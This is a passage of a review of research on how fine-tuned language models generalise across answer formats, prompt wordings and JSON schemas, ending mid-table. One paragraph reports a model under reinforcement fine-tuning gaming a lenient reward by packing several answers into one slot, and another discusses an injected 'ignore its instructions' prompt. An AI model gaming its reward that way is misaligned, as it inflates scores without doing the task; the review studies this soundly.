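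| GLM4-9B | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open | pass@4 | pass^4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| FormatMix, random | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| FormatMix, targeted | 51.1% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
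| Full format | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |

Extra multiple-choice training raised multiple-choice accuracy by 5.5 points but did not change pass^4. FormatMix raised pass^4 by 5 to 6 points with the same number of training prompts, so the variety of formats mattered, not just the amount of training. Even after full-format training, the model failed in at least one format on almost four-fifths of the questions it could solve in another.

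The 15.5-point rise in pass@4 from the untuned model to full-format training means less than it seems to, because nearly all of it is a rise in true/false accuracy, and guessing works best in that format. Pass@4 is the share of questions solved as true/false plus the share solved only in other formats, and the second share rose only from 14.1% to 14.8%.

Dividing pass^4 by fill-in accuracy avoids this problem, because every question solved in all four formats is also solved as a fill-in. Of the questions that GLM4-9B solved as fill-ins, it solved 49% in all four formats before training and 60% after full-format training. The two FormatMix versions reached 61% and 62%, so by this measure expanding 30% of the questions worked as well as expanding all of them. The model trained only on multiple choice rose to 53%, but mostly because it solved fewer fill-ins.

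Choosing the questions by their inconsistency made little difference. Targeted selection beat random selection in pass^4 by about 19 of the 2,366 test questions. When Liu and colleagues expanded only 10% of the questions, random selection still achieved 54% of the full-format gain in pass^4, and targeted selection achieved 63%.

### Another model family, a larger model and unrelated questions

| Model and training | pass@4 | pass^4 | Ratio |
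|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 67.1% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice only | 75.0% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FormatMix, random 30% | 89.0% | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FormatMix, targeted 30% | 85.0% | 11.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full format | 90.1% | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untuned | 74.0% | 15.3% | 20.7% |
| GLM4-32B, untuned | 89.9% | 26.0% | 28.9% |
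| GLM4-32B, FormatMix, targeted 30% | 90.9% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| GLM4-32B, full format | 93.3% | 31.1% | 33.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same contrast between multi-format and multiple-choice training, and full-format training doubled its pass^4. Random selection did better than targeted selection for this model, which is another reason not to treat the targeting as important. The larger models were more consistent before this training than the smaller ones were after it. GLM4-32B still gained 5.1 points of pass^4 from full-format training, but there was no control trained only on multiple choice, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the formats.

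The results on unrelated questions are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues tested the GLM4-9B models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that each come in only one format, so they could report accuracy but not pass^4. Full-format training raised accuracy from 54.3% to 55.2% on multiple choice, from 62.1% to 62.3% on true/false and from 23.4% to 24.6% on open questions. The model trained only on multiple choice did better than the full-format model on multiple choice (56.0%) and true/false (62.6%) but worse on open questions (22.3%).

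They describe this pattern as broadly consistent with their main results. But true/false accuracy rose by only 0.1 points here, compared with 15 points on their own test set, and both FormatMix versions got slightly worse. One possible reason is that performance on BIG-Bench Hard is limited by reasoning, which a change of format can't improve. The models might also have learned something particular to the rewritten true/false statements, such as how false statements made from wrong options tend to read. The accuracy figures can't separate these explanations.

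The screening and rewriting used to build the test set removed 85% of the original questions, including those that depend on comparing the options, so the results apply to questions with a short and definite answer. Human annotators judged that 92% of a sample of rewrites preserved the intended answer. On the other 8%, a sensible answer could be counted as inconsistent, though the two-out-of-three rule reduces this effect.

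### Letters, short answers and ranked lists in medicine

Doctors often need several possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, but in most medical training data the correct answer is a single letter. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a letter, a short text or a ranked list, and tested each version in all three formats. For SFT, they used responses from a larger Qwen3 model that reasoned through each question before answering, and kept only those with a correct answer.

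They also trained versions with reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge model scored the short answers and lists below. A list counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it.

| Training | Letter | Short answer | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| SFT on letters | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
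| SFT on short answers | 37.7% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| SFT on lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| RFT on letters | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| RFT on short answers | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| RFT on lists, scored by a judge | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% |

The model with SFT on lists kept writing lists when the prompt asked for a letter or a short answer, and the researchers could not extract a single answer from them. It scored 1.2% on short answers, which can't be due to a lack of knowledge, since nearly half of its lists contained the right answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that lists of answers are rare in earlier training, so the model came to associate recalling medical facts with writing a list. Whatever the cause, the model had learned to write a list for every medical question, regardless of what the prompt required.

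Training on letters transferred surprisingly well to the other formats. The model with SFT on letters did better on short answers than the model with SFT on short answers, and it had the highest list accuracy of the three. But its lists averaged 142 items, compared with 2.5 for the list-trained model, and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. When the credit for a right answer is divided by its position in the list, the list-trained model scores 41.9% and the letter-trained model 39.7%.

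The untuned model's 13.4% on letters also calls for caution, because it rose to 31.2% when the prompt told the model to reason first. Much of the gain from training on letters probably came from giving usable answers more often, like the gains that came with format validity in earlier experiments.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude that RFT generalises more robustly across formats than SFT, but their results support this only for models trained on lists, where RFT preserved some ability to answer in the other formats. SFT on letters matched or beat RFT on letters in every format, and RFT on short answers left the model worse at short answers than it was before training.

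The last result arose because the reward for a short answer checked only whether the reference text appeared anywhere in the response, so the model learned to put several answers in the space for one. This earned it higher rewards in training, but the judge in the evaluation marked the answers down. Changing the judge used as the reward for list training from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved transfer to short answers, raising accuracy on them from 30.4% to 43.2%, while list accuracy hardly changed. What a model learns from RFT on a format therefore depends partly on how the reward function scores near misses and extra answers.

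### Full-text answers under reinforcement learning

In *OMNI-THINK*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. Both versions reasoned before giving a final answer, but one had to give the letter of an option and the other had to write the answer in full. The training method samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

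On MMLU-Pro with free-form prompts, the model trained on full text scored 51% and the letter-trained model scored 41%. The letter-trained model was slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice prompts. The untuned model scored 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, so letter training seems not to have helped on free-form prompts, though it may not have hurt either.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to deeper semantic understanding and less reliance on shallow pattern matching. The accuracy figures alone don't establish this, and the task was less open than "free-form" suggests. The training prompts for full-text answers still included the candidate answers, without letters, and the reward required an exact match with the right one. The test prompts probably included them too, because exact matches are hard to get otherwise. In the medical study, the untuned version of the same model exactly matched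 the reference on only 7.9% of short answers, although the judge accepted 43.2%.

The comparison is therefore mainly between copying out the chosen option and giving its label. With full-text answers, the model doesn't have to match an option to its letter (symbol binding), and it must write out a complete option to earn a reward, so randomly guessing a letter is no longer enough. Either change could make the training signal more useful, but neither shows that the model would recall the answer without seeing it among the options.

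### Where the three studies agree and conflict

All three studies found that a skill can remain tied to the format used in training. Liu and colleagues saw fill-in accuracy fall after multiple-choice training, Taveekitworachai and colleagues got lists in reply to every kind of prompt, and Li and colleagues found a 10-point gap on free-form prompts. Gan and colleagues found an extreme case of this on an inference task.

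The three studies' results conflict on letter training. In the medical study, it improved short answers by 5 points under SFT and 3 under RFT. In the other two, it did not improve open or free-form answers. The content of the training responses may explain part of this difference. The medical SFT responses contained a larger model's reasoning, so the letter was a tiny part of the text that contributed to the loss, and the model could learn a good deal of medicine from the rest. Liu and colleagues' multiple-choice items, by contrast, have a letter as their reference answer.

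Reasoning can't explain all of it, because Li and colleagues' letter-trained model also reasoned before it answered. Results also differ between the medical models. AlphaMed, an existing model, started from the same Qwen model as the RFT model in the table and was trained with reinforcement learning on the same set of medical multiple-choice questions. It scored 9.5% on short answers, while the RFT model scored 46.3%. Taveekitworachai and colleagues mention that AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps and without their format reward, but changing either one in smaller experiments had little effect on their own model. Further training on short answers raised AlphaMed's score to 38.4%, so it had probably kept most of the knowledge.

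Results also differ on which single format is best. Full text was better in *OMNI-THINK*, while letters were at least as good as short answers in medicine and better than full text in Sood and Savelka's HellaSwag test. The safest reading is that the name of the format matters less than whether the training shows the model wrong alternatives, includes reasoning and gives credit only for an answer that meets the request.

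### Several wordings of one instruction

A prompt's wording can also vary while the answer format stays the same. Single-template tuning uses one wording for each dataset, while multi-template tuning presents the same records in several. Multi-template tuning goes back at least to FLAN, which used ten templates per dataset. In a University of Potsdam master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared the main ways of using the additional wordings.

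In the thesis, Sadrieh tuned all the weights of two base models, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. For two larger ones, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, Sadrieh used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training data came from 48 datasets with human-written templates. Sadrieh then tested the models on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, with templates the models had not seen. The main score was Rouge-L.

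To measure stability, Sadrieh calculated how much the score $s_l$ on one example varies over its $k$ templates:

$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\left(s_l - \bar{s}\right)^2$$

A model that is right under three of four templates has a variance of 0.19 on that example, and one that is right under two has 0.25. A model that is always wrong has a variance of zero, so the average includes only examples that the model answers acceptably under at least one template.

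Average accuracy can hide how much a model's success on a single example depends on the template's wording. Suppose one template works only on the first of two examples and another works only on the second. Both average 50%, but the wording determines whether the model gets each example right. Searching for one good template can't remove this kind of instability. When Sadrieh compared templates by their averages over a whole dataset instead of on each example, the gap between the best and worst template shrank by 54% on average. It shrank by more than 70% on two of the tasks, natural language inference on the ANLI datasets and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

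### Losses that reward agreement

The simplest multi-template method mixes all the prompts and trains on them as usual. Consistency methods add a penalty for giving different outputs to different wordings. For each wording $l$, PPCL, the method that Sadrieh tested, averages the model's next-token distributions over the response to get $\bar{p}_l$. It then adds the average divergence between pairs of wordings to the ordinary loss:

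$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda \cdot \underset{l < l'}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \mathrm{JS}\left(\bar{p}_l, \bar{p}_{l'}\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty is equally low whether the model gives the same right answer or the same wrong answer to every wording, so the ordinary loss has to train the model to answer correctly.

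Contrastive methods compare the model's internal states instead of its outputs. CoIN takes a prompt with state $h$, the same example in another wording with state $h^+$, and two prompts about a different example with states $h^-$. It adds this loss, where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{h^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h^-)/\tau}}$$

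The loss falls as the states for two wordings of one example move together and the states for different examples move apart. One of the different examples has the same wording as the first prompt, so the model can't reduce the loss by grouping prompts by wording. A weakness of CoIN is that it reads the state at the last token of the target response, after the model has processed the right answer. Sadrieh found that the method aligned states for labels more than states for prompts.

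### When two phrasings pull in opposite directions

Sadrieh's own methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, keep the loss the same but change how training combines gradients. A parameter's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases, and training moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. If two phrasings of the same examples give a parameter gradients with opposite signs, training on one would raise the parameter and training on the other would lower it, so an ordinary average of the gradients partly cancels them.

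Prompt-TIES first sets the smallest 20% of each phrasing's gradients to zero. For every parameter, it then adds up what is left and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the gradients with that sign. Here is a made-up example with five parameters, so trimming removes one value from each phrasing:

| Parameter | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Ordinary average | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
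| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 (trimmed) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.1 (trimmed) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The phrasings conflict on parameters 1 and 5. For parameter 1, the values add up to 0.4, so the positive sign is kept and the −0.2 is discarded. Prompt-DARE follows the same steps except that it removes a random 20% of the values and multiplies the rest by 1.25 to compensate.

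It isn't obvious that Prompt-TIES should make a model more even-handed. For a very small step, a phrasing's loss falls in proportion to the dot product of its original gradient and the combined one. Compared with the ordinary average, Prompt-TIES raises that dot product from 0.49 to 0.89 for phrasing 1 and lowers it from 0.30 to 0.25 for phrasing 2. With two phrasings, the method follows the one with the larger gradient wherever they conflict. The phrasing it follows may change over many batches and with more phrasings, so experiments are needed to tell whether the method reduces variance.

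Gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs on 57.2% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B and 63% in Llama3.1-8B. In Llama3.2-1B, ordinary averaging lost 19.7% of the gradient's magnitude. The percentages of parameters in conflict make the problem look worse than it is, because one phrasing with the opposite sign counts as a conflict even if its gradient is tiny. With five phrasings and random signs, about 94% of parameters would be in conflict. Overall, the gradients pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which fits Sadrieh's suggestion that later layers depend less on the exact wording.

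### What each method did to accuracy and variance

| Method | Accuracy on unseen tasks | Variance on single examples |
|---|---|---|
| All templates, shuffled | 1.4 to 4.1 points above the average single-template model | No reliable reduction |
| All wordings of an example in one batch | Usually lowest of the plain multi-template methods | Usually highest of these |
| PPCL (consistency) | Best on Llama3.1-8B, below a single-template model on both Qwen models | The same pattern |
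| CoIN (contrastive) | No better than the best plain method | No better than the best plain method |
| Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, small models | Some loss on Llama3.2-1B, highest on Qwen3-0.6B | About half that of the other methods |
| Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, 8B models | No clear advantage | Low, but not the lowest |

Shuffling was hard to beat on accuracy and needs no extra machinery. It also means the developer doesn't have to choose one template, a choice that made a difference of 8.4 points on Qwen3-8B. The gradient methods gave more stable results, but only on the two small models. Sadrieh attributes their failure on the larger models to LoRA, because its updates for different phrasings may not share a common set of coordinates. That could be right, but the comparison used full tuning for every small model and LoRA for every large one, so the effect of the tuning method can't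 be separated from the effect of size. The 8-billion-parameter models also had much less variance to remove.

Variance on single examples fell, but some templates still scored much worse than others. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was 34% of the average score for Llama3.1-8B and 57% for Llama3.2-1B.

Answers that vary less between wordings can still be wrong. Sadrieh looked at six unstable examples from COPA, where a model has to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Llama3.2-1B with shuffled training split its answers roughly evenly between the two choices. With Prompt-TIES, it gave the same answer to every wording on four of the six examples, but one of those four answers was wrong. The models always wrote one of the two permitted choices, so only their choice between them varied. On the whole test set, the differences between templates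 shrank when Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the permitted answers instead of scoring generated text. This suggests that wording also affects what a model writes when its ranking of the answers stays the same.

### What held-out formats show

Full-format training and FormatMix included every format that Liu and colleagues later used in their main test. A higher pass^4 could therefore mean that the model learned to find an answer and then express it in the requested format, or that it learned four separate ways to answer, each of which works on new questions. Memorization of the test questions can't explain the higher score, because no version of them appeared in training.

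The missing experiment is to train a model on three of the formats and test it on the fourth, leaving out each format in turn. If accuracy in the unseen format rose nearly as much as it does when training includes that format, the model would have learned something that the formats share. For structured output, the equivalent would be to test the model on a JSON schema absent from training.

The model trained only on multiple choice showed almost no transfer to its three held-out formats. True/false accuracy rose by 1 point, open answers stayed level and fill-ins fell by 2 points. One format was not enough, but this result leaves open whether three would be. In medicine, the model trained with SFT on short answers scored 37.7% on letter answers, a format it was not trained on, only 2 points below the model that was. That is better evidence of a shared skill, even if part of the gain over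 the untuned model came from more usable answers.

The evidence on wording is mixed. Sadrieh tested the models on new examples with trained templates and on new tasks with unseen templates. Multi-template training beat single-template training in both cases, but by more on the trained templates. On the small models, adding templates generally improved accuracy and stability on the unseen tasks too, while each further template helped less on the trained tasks. What the models learned was partly familiarity with particular wordings, though some of it applied to new ones. PPCL trains most directly for agreement, yet its gains carried over least reliably. Audits of deployed models should therefore include wordings that the developers are unlikely to have used.

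Agreement between formats also tests only invariance. Pass^4 is stricter than Sadrieh's variance because it gives no credit for the same wrong answer in every format, and the false statements in the true/false format make it harder to pass by always agreeing. But all four versions of a question have the same underlying answer, so pass^4 doesn't test sensitivity, which would require changing a fact in the question so that a different answer becomes correct.

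## Valid structure and correct content in JSON output

A person or a judge model can still read a ranked list or a short answer with a small formatting error. JSON usually goes straight to a program, which may stop at a missing bracket or store a wrong number without warning. Developers can prevent most missing brackets by blocking malformed output during generation or by training the model to avoid it, but preventing wrong numbers is a separate problem.

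Suppose a model has to turn the sentence "The bladder stores urine and holds about 500 ml" into a record. The schema, a formal description of the output's fields, types and nesting, requires two fields. `organ` must be "kidney", "bladder", "liver" or "lung", and `volume_ml` must be a whole number.

| Output | Parses as JSON | Fits the schema | Holds the right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"organ": "bladder", "volume_ml": 500` | No | No | Yes, to a human reader |
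| `{"organ": "bladder", "volume_ml": "about 500"}` | Yes | No, the volume is text | Yes, to a human reader |
| `{"organ": "kidney", "volume_ml": 500}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"organ": "bladder", "volume_ml": 500}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program can check the first two levels without the original sentence, but it needs that sentence or a reference answer to check the values. The first two rows show that content can be right when the structure is wrong, so a scorer that accepts only valid objects will count some formatting errors as errors of knowledge.

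### How constrained decoding enforces a schema

The software for constrained decoding first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid. It then repeats these steps for every token:

1. The decoder tracks the state, meaning the point in the grammar that the text has reached. After `{"organ": "`, for example, only one of the four organ names can follow.
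2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it would without a schema.
3. The decoder masks the forbidden tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It samples a token from this new distribution and updates the state. Generation can end only where the grammar allows it.

For a token $x_t$ that follows the text $x_{<t}$, steps 3 and 4 amount to

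$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ is allowed}]}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Here are made-up probabilities for the first word of the `organ` field:

| Next word | Before masking | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
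| urinary | 0.60 | 0 |
| kidney | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| bladder | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| liver | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| lung | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Anything else | 0.07 | 0 |

Without the mask, this model would most likely have written "urinary bladder", which is the right organ but not a name the schema lists. The mask removes that option, and its probability doesn't move to "bladder" because the decoder compares strings, not meanings. The constrained output always fits the schema but names the wrong organ 70% of the time.

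The mask also checks only the next token. Suppose the permitted answers are "bladder" and "left lung". A model gives "bladder" and "left" a probability of 0.5 each, but after "left" it would continue with "kidney" 98% of the time. The decoder allows "left" because a valid answer begins with it, but must then follow it with "lung". "Left lung" now appears in half of the outputs, although the unconstrained model would have written it 1% of the time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax* that several methods try to correct this by sampling complete valid outputs in proportion to their original probabilities. Exact sampling takes too much computation, so these methods approximate it.

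Constrained decoding guarantees valid structure only for outputs that finish. A response that reaches its token limit before the closing bracket is still invalid. This may partly explain why, in Lee and colleagues' tests of six open models, constrained decoding raised the share of valid JSON from 65.0% to 96.2% rather than 100%.

### Valid calls to the wrong function

Function calling is one of the main uses of JSON output. The model writes an object that names a function and its arguments, and other software runs the function. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured how often such calls were valid and how often they matched the expected function and arguments. The last column shows how often each model made no call when none of the available functions applied.

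| Model | Valid without constraint | Correct without constraint | Valid with constraint | Correct with constraint | Made no call when none applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 52.0% | 100% | 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 55.5% | 100% | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 54.5% | 100% | 54.5% | 46.0% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls every time, so the constraint repaired none, and close to half of their calls remained wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points and the share of correct calls by 5.5 points. If it left the other calls unchanged, about a third of the repaired calls were correct, compared with 62% of the calls that were valid from the start. Qwen3-8B probably gained for the same reason T0 did when its labels were restricted, which is that a format rule had hidden some correct answers.

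Mistral's 46% is a worse problem for deployment. When no function applied, the model still called one more than half the time, much as other models choose a letter when no multiple-choice option is correct. A schema can't catch this error because an unnecessary call can still conform to it.

In a more extreme case, constrained decoding produced valid output with almost no content. Lee and colleagues required GPT-5.4 nano to answer competition mathematics problems in XML, which encloses each field in named tags. Its accuracy was 59 points lower with constrained decoding than in free text. In one response, the answer field contained only "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." On one prompt, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. GPT-5.4 nano had no such trouble with JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training for structured output focused on JSON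 and did not carry over to other grammars.

### What training for structure adds

Training can make a model produce the structure without a mask. In the best-documented recent attempt, Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-4B to write recipes as nested JSON. As in *OMNI-THINK*, training reinforces the responses that score above their group's average. The score combines five rewards:

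| Reward | What the response must do | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Parse as JSON | 1 | 1.0 |
| Structure | Contain every required key | 1 | 1.0 |
| Format | Use a code block, labelled as JSON | Up to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Correctness | Share words with the reference answer | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Length | Stay within set limits | −0.1 if it doesn't | 0.1 |

A response with perfect structure and entirely wrong values earns 2.4 points, and correct values can add only 0.5. Comparing responses within each group reduces the risk that the model learns to produce well-structured output with wrong values. Once all the responses in a group have the right structure, they earn the same structural rewards, so only correctness and length can put one above the average. In training, validity rose quickly over the first 100 steps, while correctness rose more slowly until step 250. Hu and Wu attribute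 this order to the heavier weights on structure.

On recipes, they compared the trained model with several others. The content score below combines word overlap with a rating by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Parses as JSON | Structural accuracy | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no extra training | 82.1% | 45.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 72.1% | 65.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with constrained decoding | 100% | 99.8% | 79.5% |
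| Qwen3-4B after RL-Struct | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-3.5 had the best content and the worst structural accuracy. Constrained decoding made Qwen3-4B's structure nearly perfect, but its content was no better than after SFT. RL-Struct improved both, but it also rewarded correctness, and no experiment removed that reward, so the better structure may not have contributed to the better content. When Hu and Wu removed the structure reward, structural accuracy fell to 45.6% while the content score stayed at 85.0%. They also examined failed responses by hand and found that most failures after RL-Struct were valid JSON with wrong values.

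In this study, a response can count as structurally accurate without fitting a schema. Without the validity reward, 85.2% of responses counted as structurally accurate but only 68.3% parsed as JSON, so at least 16.9% passed the structural test without being valid JSON. The test probably checks mainly for the required keys.

Hu and Wu also report results on GSM8K-JSON, where the model solves grade-school mathematics problems and answers in JSON. Structural accuracy was 85.4% after RL-Struct and 58.2% after SFT. For the untrained model, they report 25.5% in the discussion but 15.2% in the results table. The higher number is probably a mistake, since it matches the untrained result on a function-calling task. It is also unclear which model "untrained" refers to, because the untrained scores on recipes are identical to GPT-3.5's. More importantly, these figures measure only structure, so we can't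 tell from them how many of the mathematics problems the model got right.

Hu and Wu describe their results on mathematics and function calling as transfer to unseen schemas. That would be the test the multi-format studies lack, in which a model trained on some formats has to use a new one. But they report a separate SFT score for each task, which suggests they trained separately on each, and their limitations section calls the tuning schema-specific and warns that new schemas may require retraining. It is safer to conclude only that the method works on three schemas. To show transfer, they would have to test the recipe-trained model on mathematics and function calling without further training.

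They argued for training over constrained decoding mainly because it was faster. The constrained version of Qwen3-4B generated 15 tokens per second, and the trained version generated 91. That gap depends heavily on the software. Verma found that a JSON constraint reduced throughput by only 5% to 21% on a newer engine, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### When one format becomes a habit

In the medical study, a model that had learned to write ranked lists kept writing them when the prompt asked for a letter. Training on JSON could create the same kind of habit. Every prompt in RL-Struct called for JSON, so a model that answered any request with a JSON object would never have lost reward for it. Hu and Wu found that their model usually kept to JSON even when a prompt told it to ignore its instructions and write raw text, and they count this as robustness. That is correct if an attacker inserted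 the instruction, but if a user wants plain text, the model has failed to follow instructions. Nothing in the training helps the model tell the two cases apart.

General-purpose models also tend to favor certain formats. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests 34 models on 9,045 factual questions whose answers are numbered lists. Some questions need a flat list, such as the songs that received a certain nomination. Others need a nested list, with details such as the recipient and the result under each item. A response passes the format test only if it uses the right kind of list, and a separate content score measures how many items are correct and complete.

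| Model | Right format, flat | Right format, nested | Content, flat | Content, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.0% | 90.6% | 44.5% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 84.1% | 79.5% | 25.3% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 7.8% | 85.1% | 23.6% | 8.3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 76.3% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

Qwen 3 Next formats answers to nested questions nearly as well as GPT-5.4, but it scores only 7.8% on flat questions. This suggests that it adds sub-items whether or not the question calls for them, a default that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran observed in many models. Ministral 3 3B tends to leave sub-items out even when the question calls for them. Using both kinds of question tests whether a model adapts its format to the question. A benchmark with only one kind could not have distinguished this ability from a default format.

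Content scores vary largely independently of format scores. Qwen 3.5 122B formats flat lists about as well as GPT-5.4 but gets far less of the content right. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, overall content scores rose by 34 to 65 points, with Gemma 4 31B going from 16.0% to 80.5%. The models had therefore missed most of the content because they lacked knowledge, not because they had difficulty writing lists. Instruction tuning also improved the content score when models reasoned before answering. These tests used numbered lists, which are much simpler than most JSON schemas, so the balance between knowledge and formatting problems could be different for a deeply nested object.

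### Instructions inside the schema

A schema can contain instructions as well as rules, because each field may have a plain-text description, such as "the organ named in the sentence". Constrained decoding enforces field names and types but can't enforce descriptions, which affect the output only if the model reads and follows them.

Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested how much models use these descriptions. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories, according to whether the conclusion came before the reason, came after it, had no reason, or was only implied. The categories had invented names (tomil, varek, selmo and drava), so a model could learn their meaning only from the definitions. Lin put the same definitions in the schema, the system prompt or the user's message, and tested ten configurations of GPT and Claude models.

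For most models, it made little difference whether the definitions were in the schema or the system prompt. The exceptions were GPT-4.1, which scored 77.1% with the schema and 89.6% with the system prompt, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which scored 80.0% and 91.3%. There were only 48 messages, so each gap amounts to about six. GPT-5.4 did worst (68.3%) when the definitions were in the user's message, so models don't simply overlook definitions in the schema.

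Lin then kept the correct definitions in the system prompt but gave each category in the schema the definition of another. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1%. Random guessing would give 25%, and always following the schema would give 0%, so Haiku must have followed the schema most of the time. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 100% to 93.3%. GPT-5.4's did not fall. There is no obvious trend from weaker to stronger models, so it is hard to predict how a new one will behave. An outdated description in a schema could change a system's answers while every output still passed validation.

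The largest improvement came from adding a field that required written reasoning before the label. With this field, GPT-4.1 rose from 77.1% to 97.9%, GPT-5.4 from 80.0% to 100% and Haiku from 53.8% to 77.5%. Models write JSON from left to right, so reasoning in an earlier field is available when the model chooses the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points this way even with hidden reasoning switched on. In these tests, the content of the answer depended more on the fields in the schema than on where the definitions were placed.

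### Where the cost of structure arises

Researchers disagree about whether JSON makes models worse at the task itself, and about why. Let $A$ be accuracy when the model answers in free text, when the prompt requests a format, and when the decoder also enforces it. The total loss has two parts:

$$A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{enforced}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{requested}})}_{\text{cost of the request}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{requested}} - A_{\text{enforced}})}_{\text{cost of the decoder}}$$

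*The Format Tax* attributes most of the accuracy loss to the request for a format. Across the six open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the decoder lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed the effect with the request alone. Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost no accuracy on average from the request, but GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points.

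Verma reaches the opposite conclusion from 200 problems in GSM8K:

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy with JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy with JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Cost of the request, in points | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
| Cost of the decoder, in points | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

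Two of the three models did better when prompted for JSON, and all three did worse when the decoder enforced it. Verma describes the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b as noisy.

Fan (2026) offers a third account in *Capacity, Not Format*, arguing that the drop in accuracy depends on how much capacity the task leaves for formatting. Fan compared free text with a long, nested JSON schema on 100 hard competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with both, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%.

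| | Models | Main tasks | Formats | Constrained decoding tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
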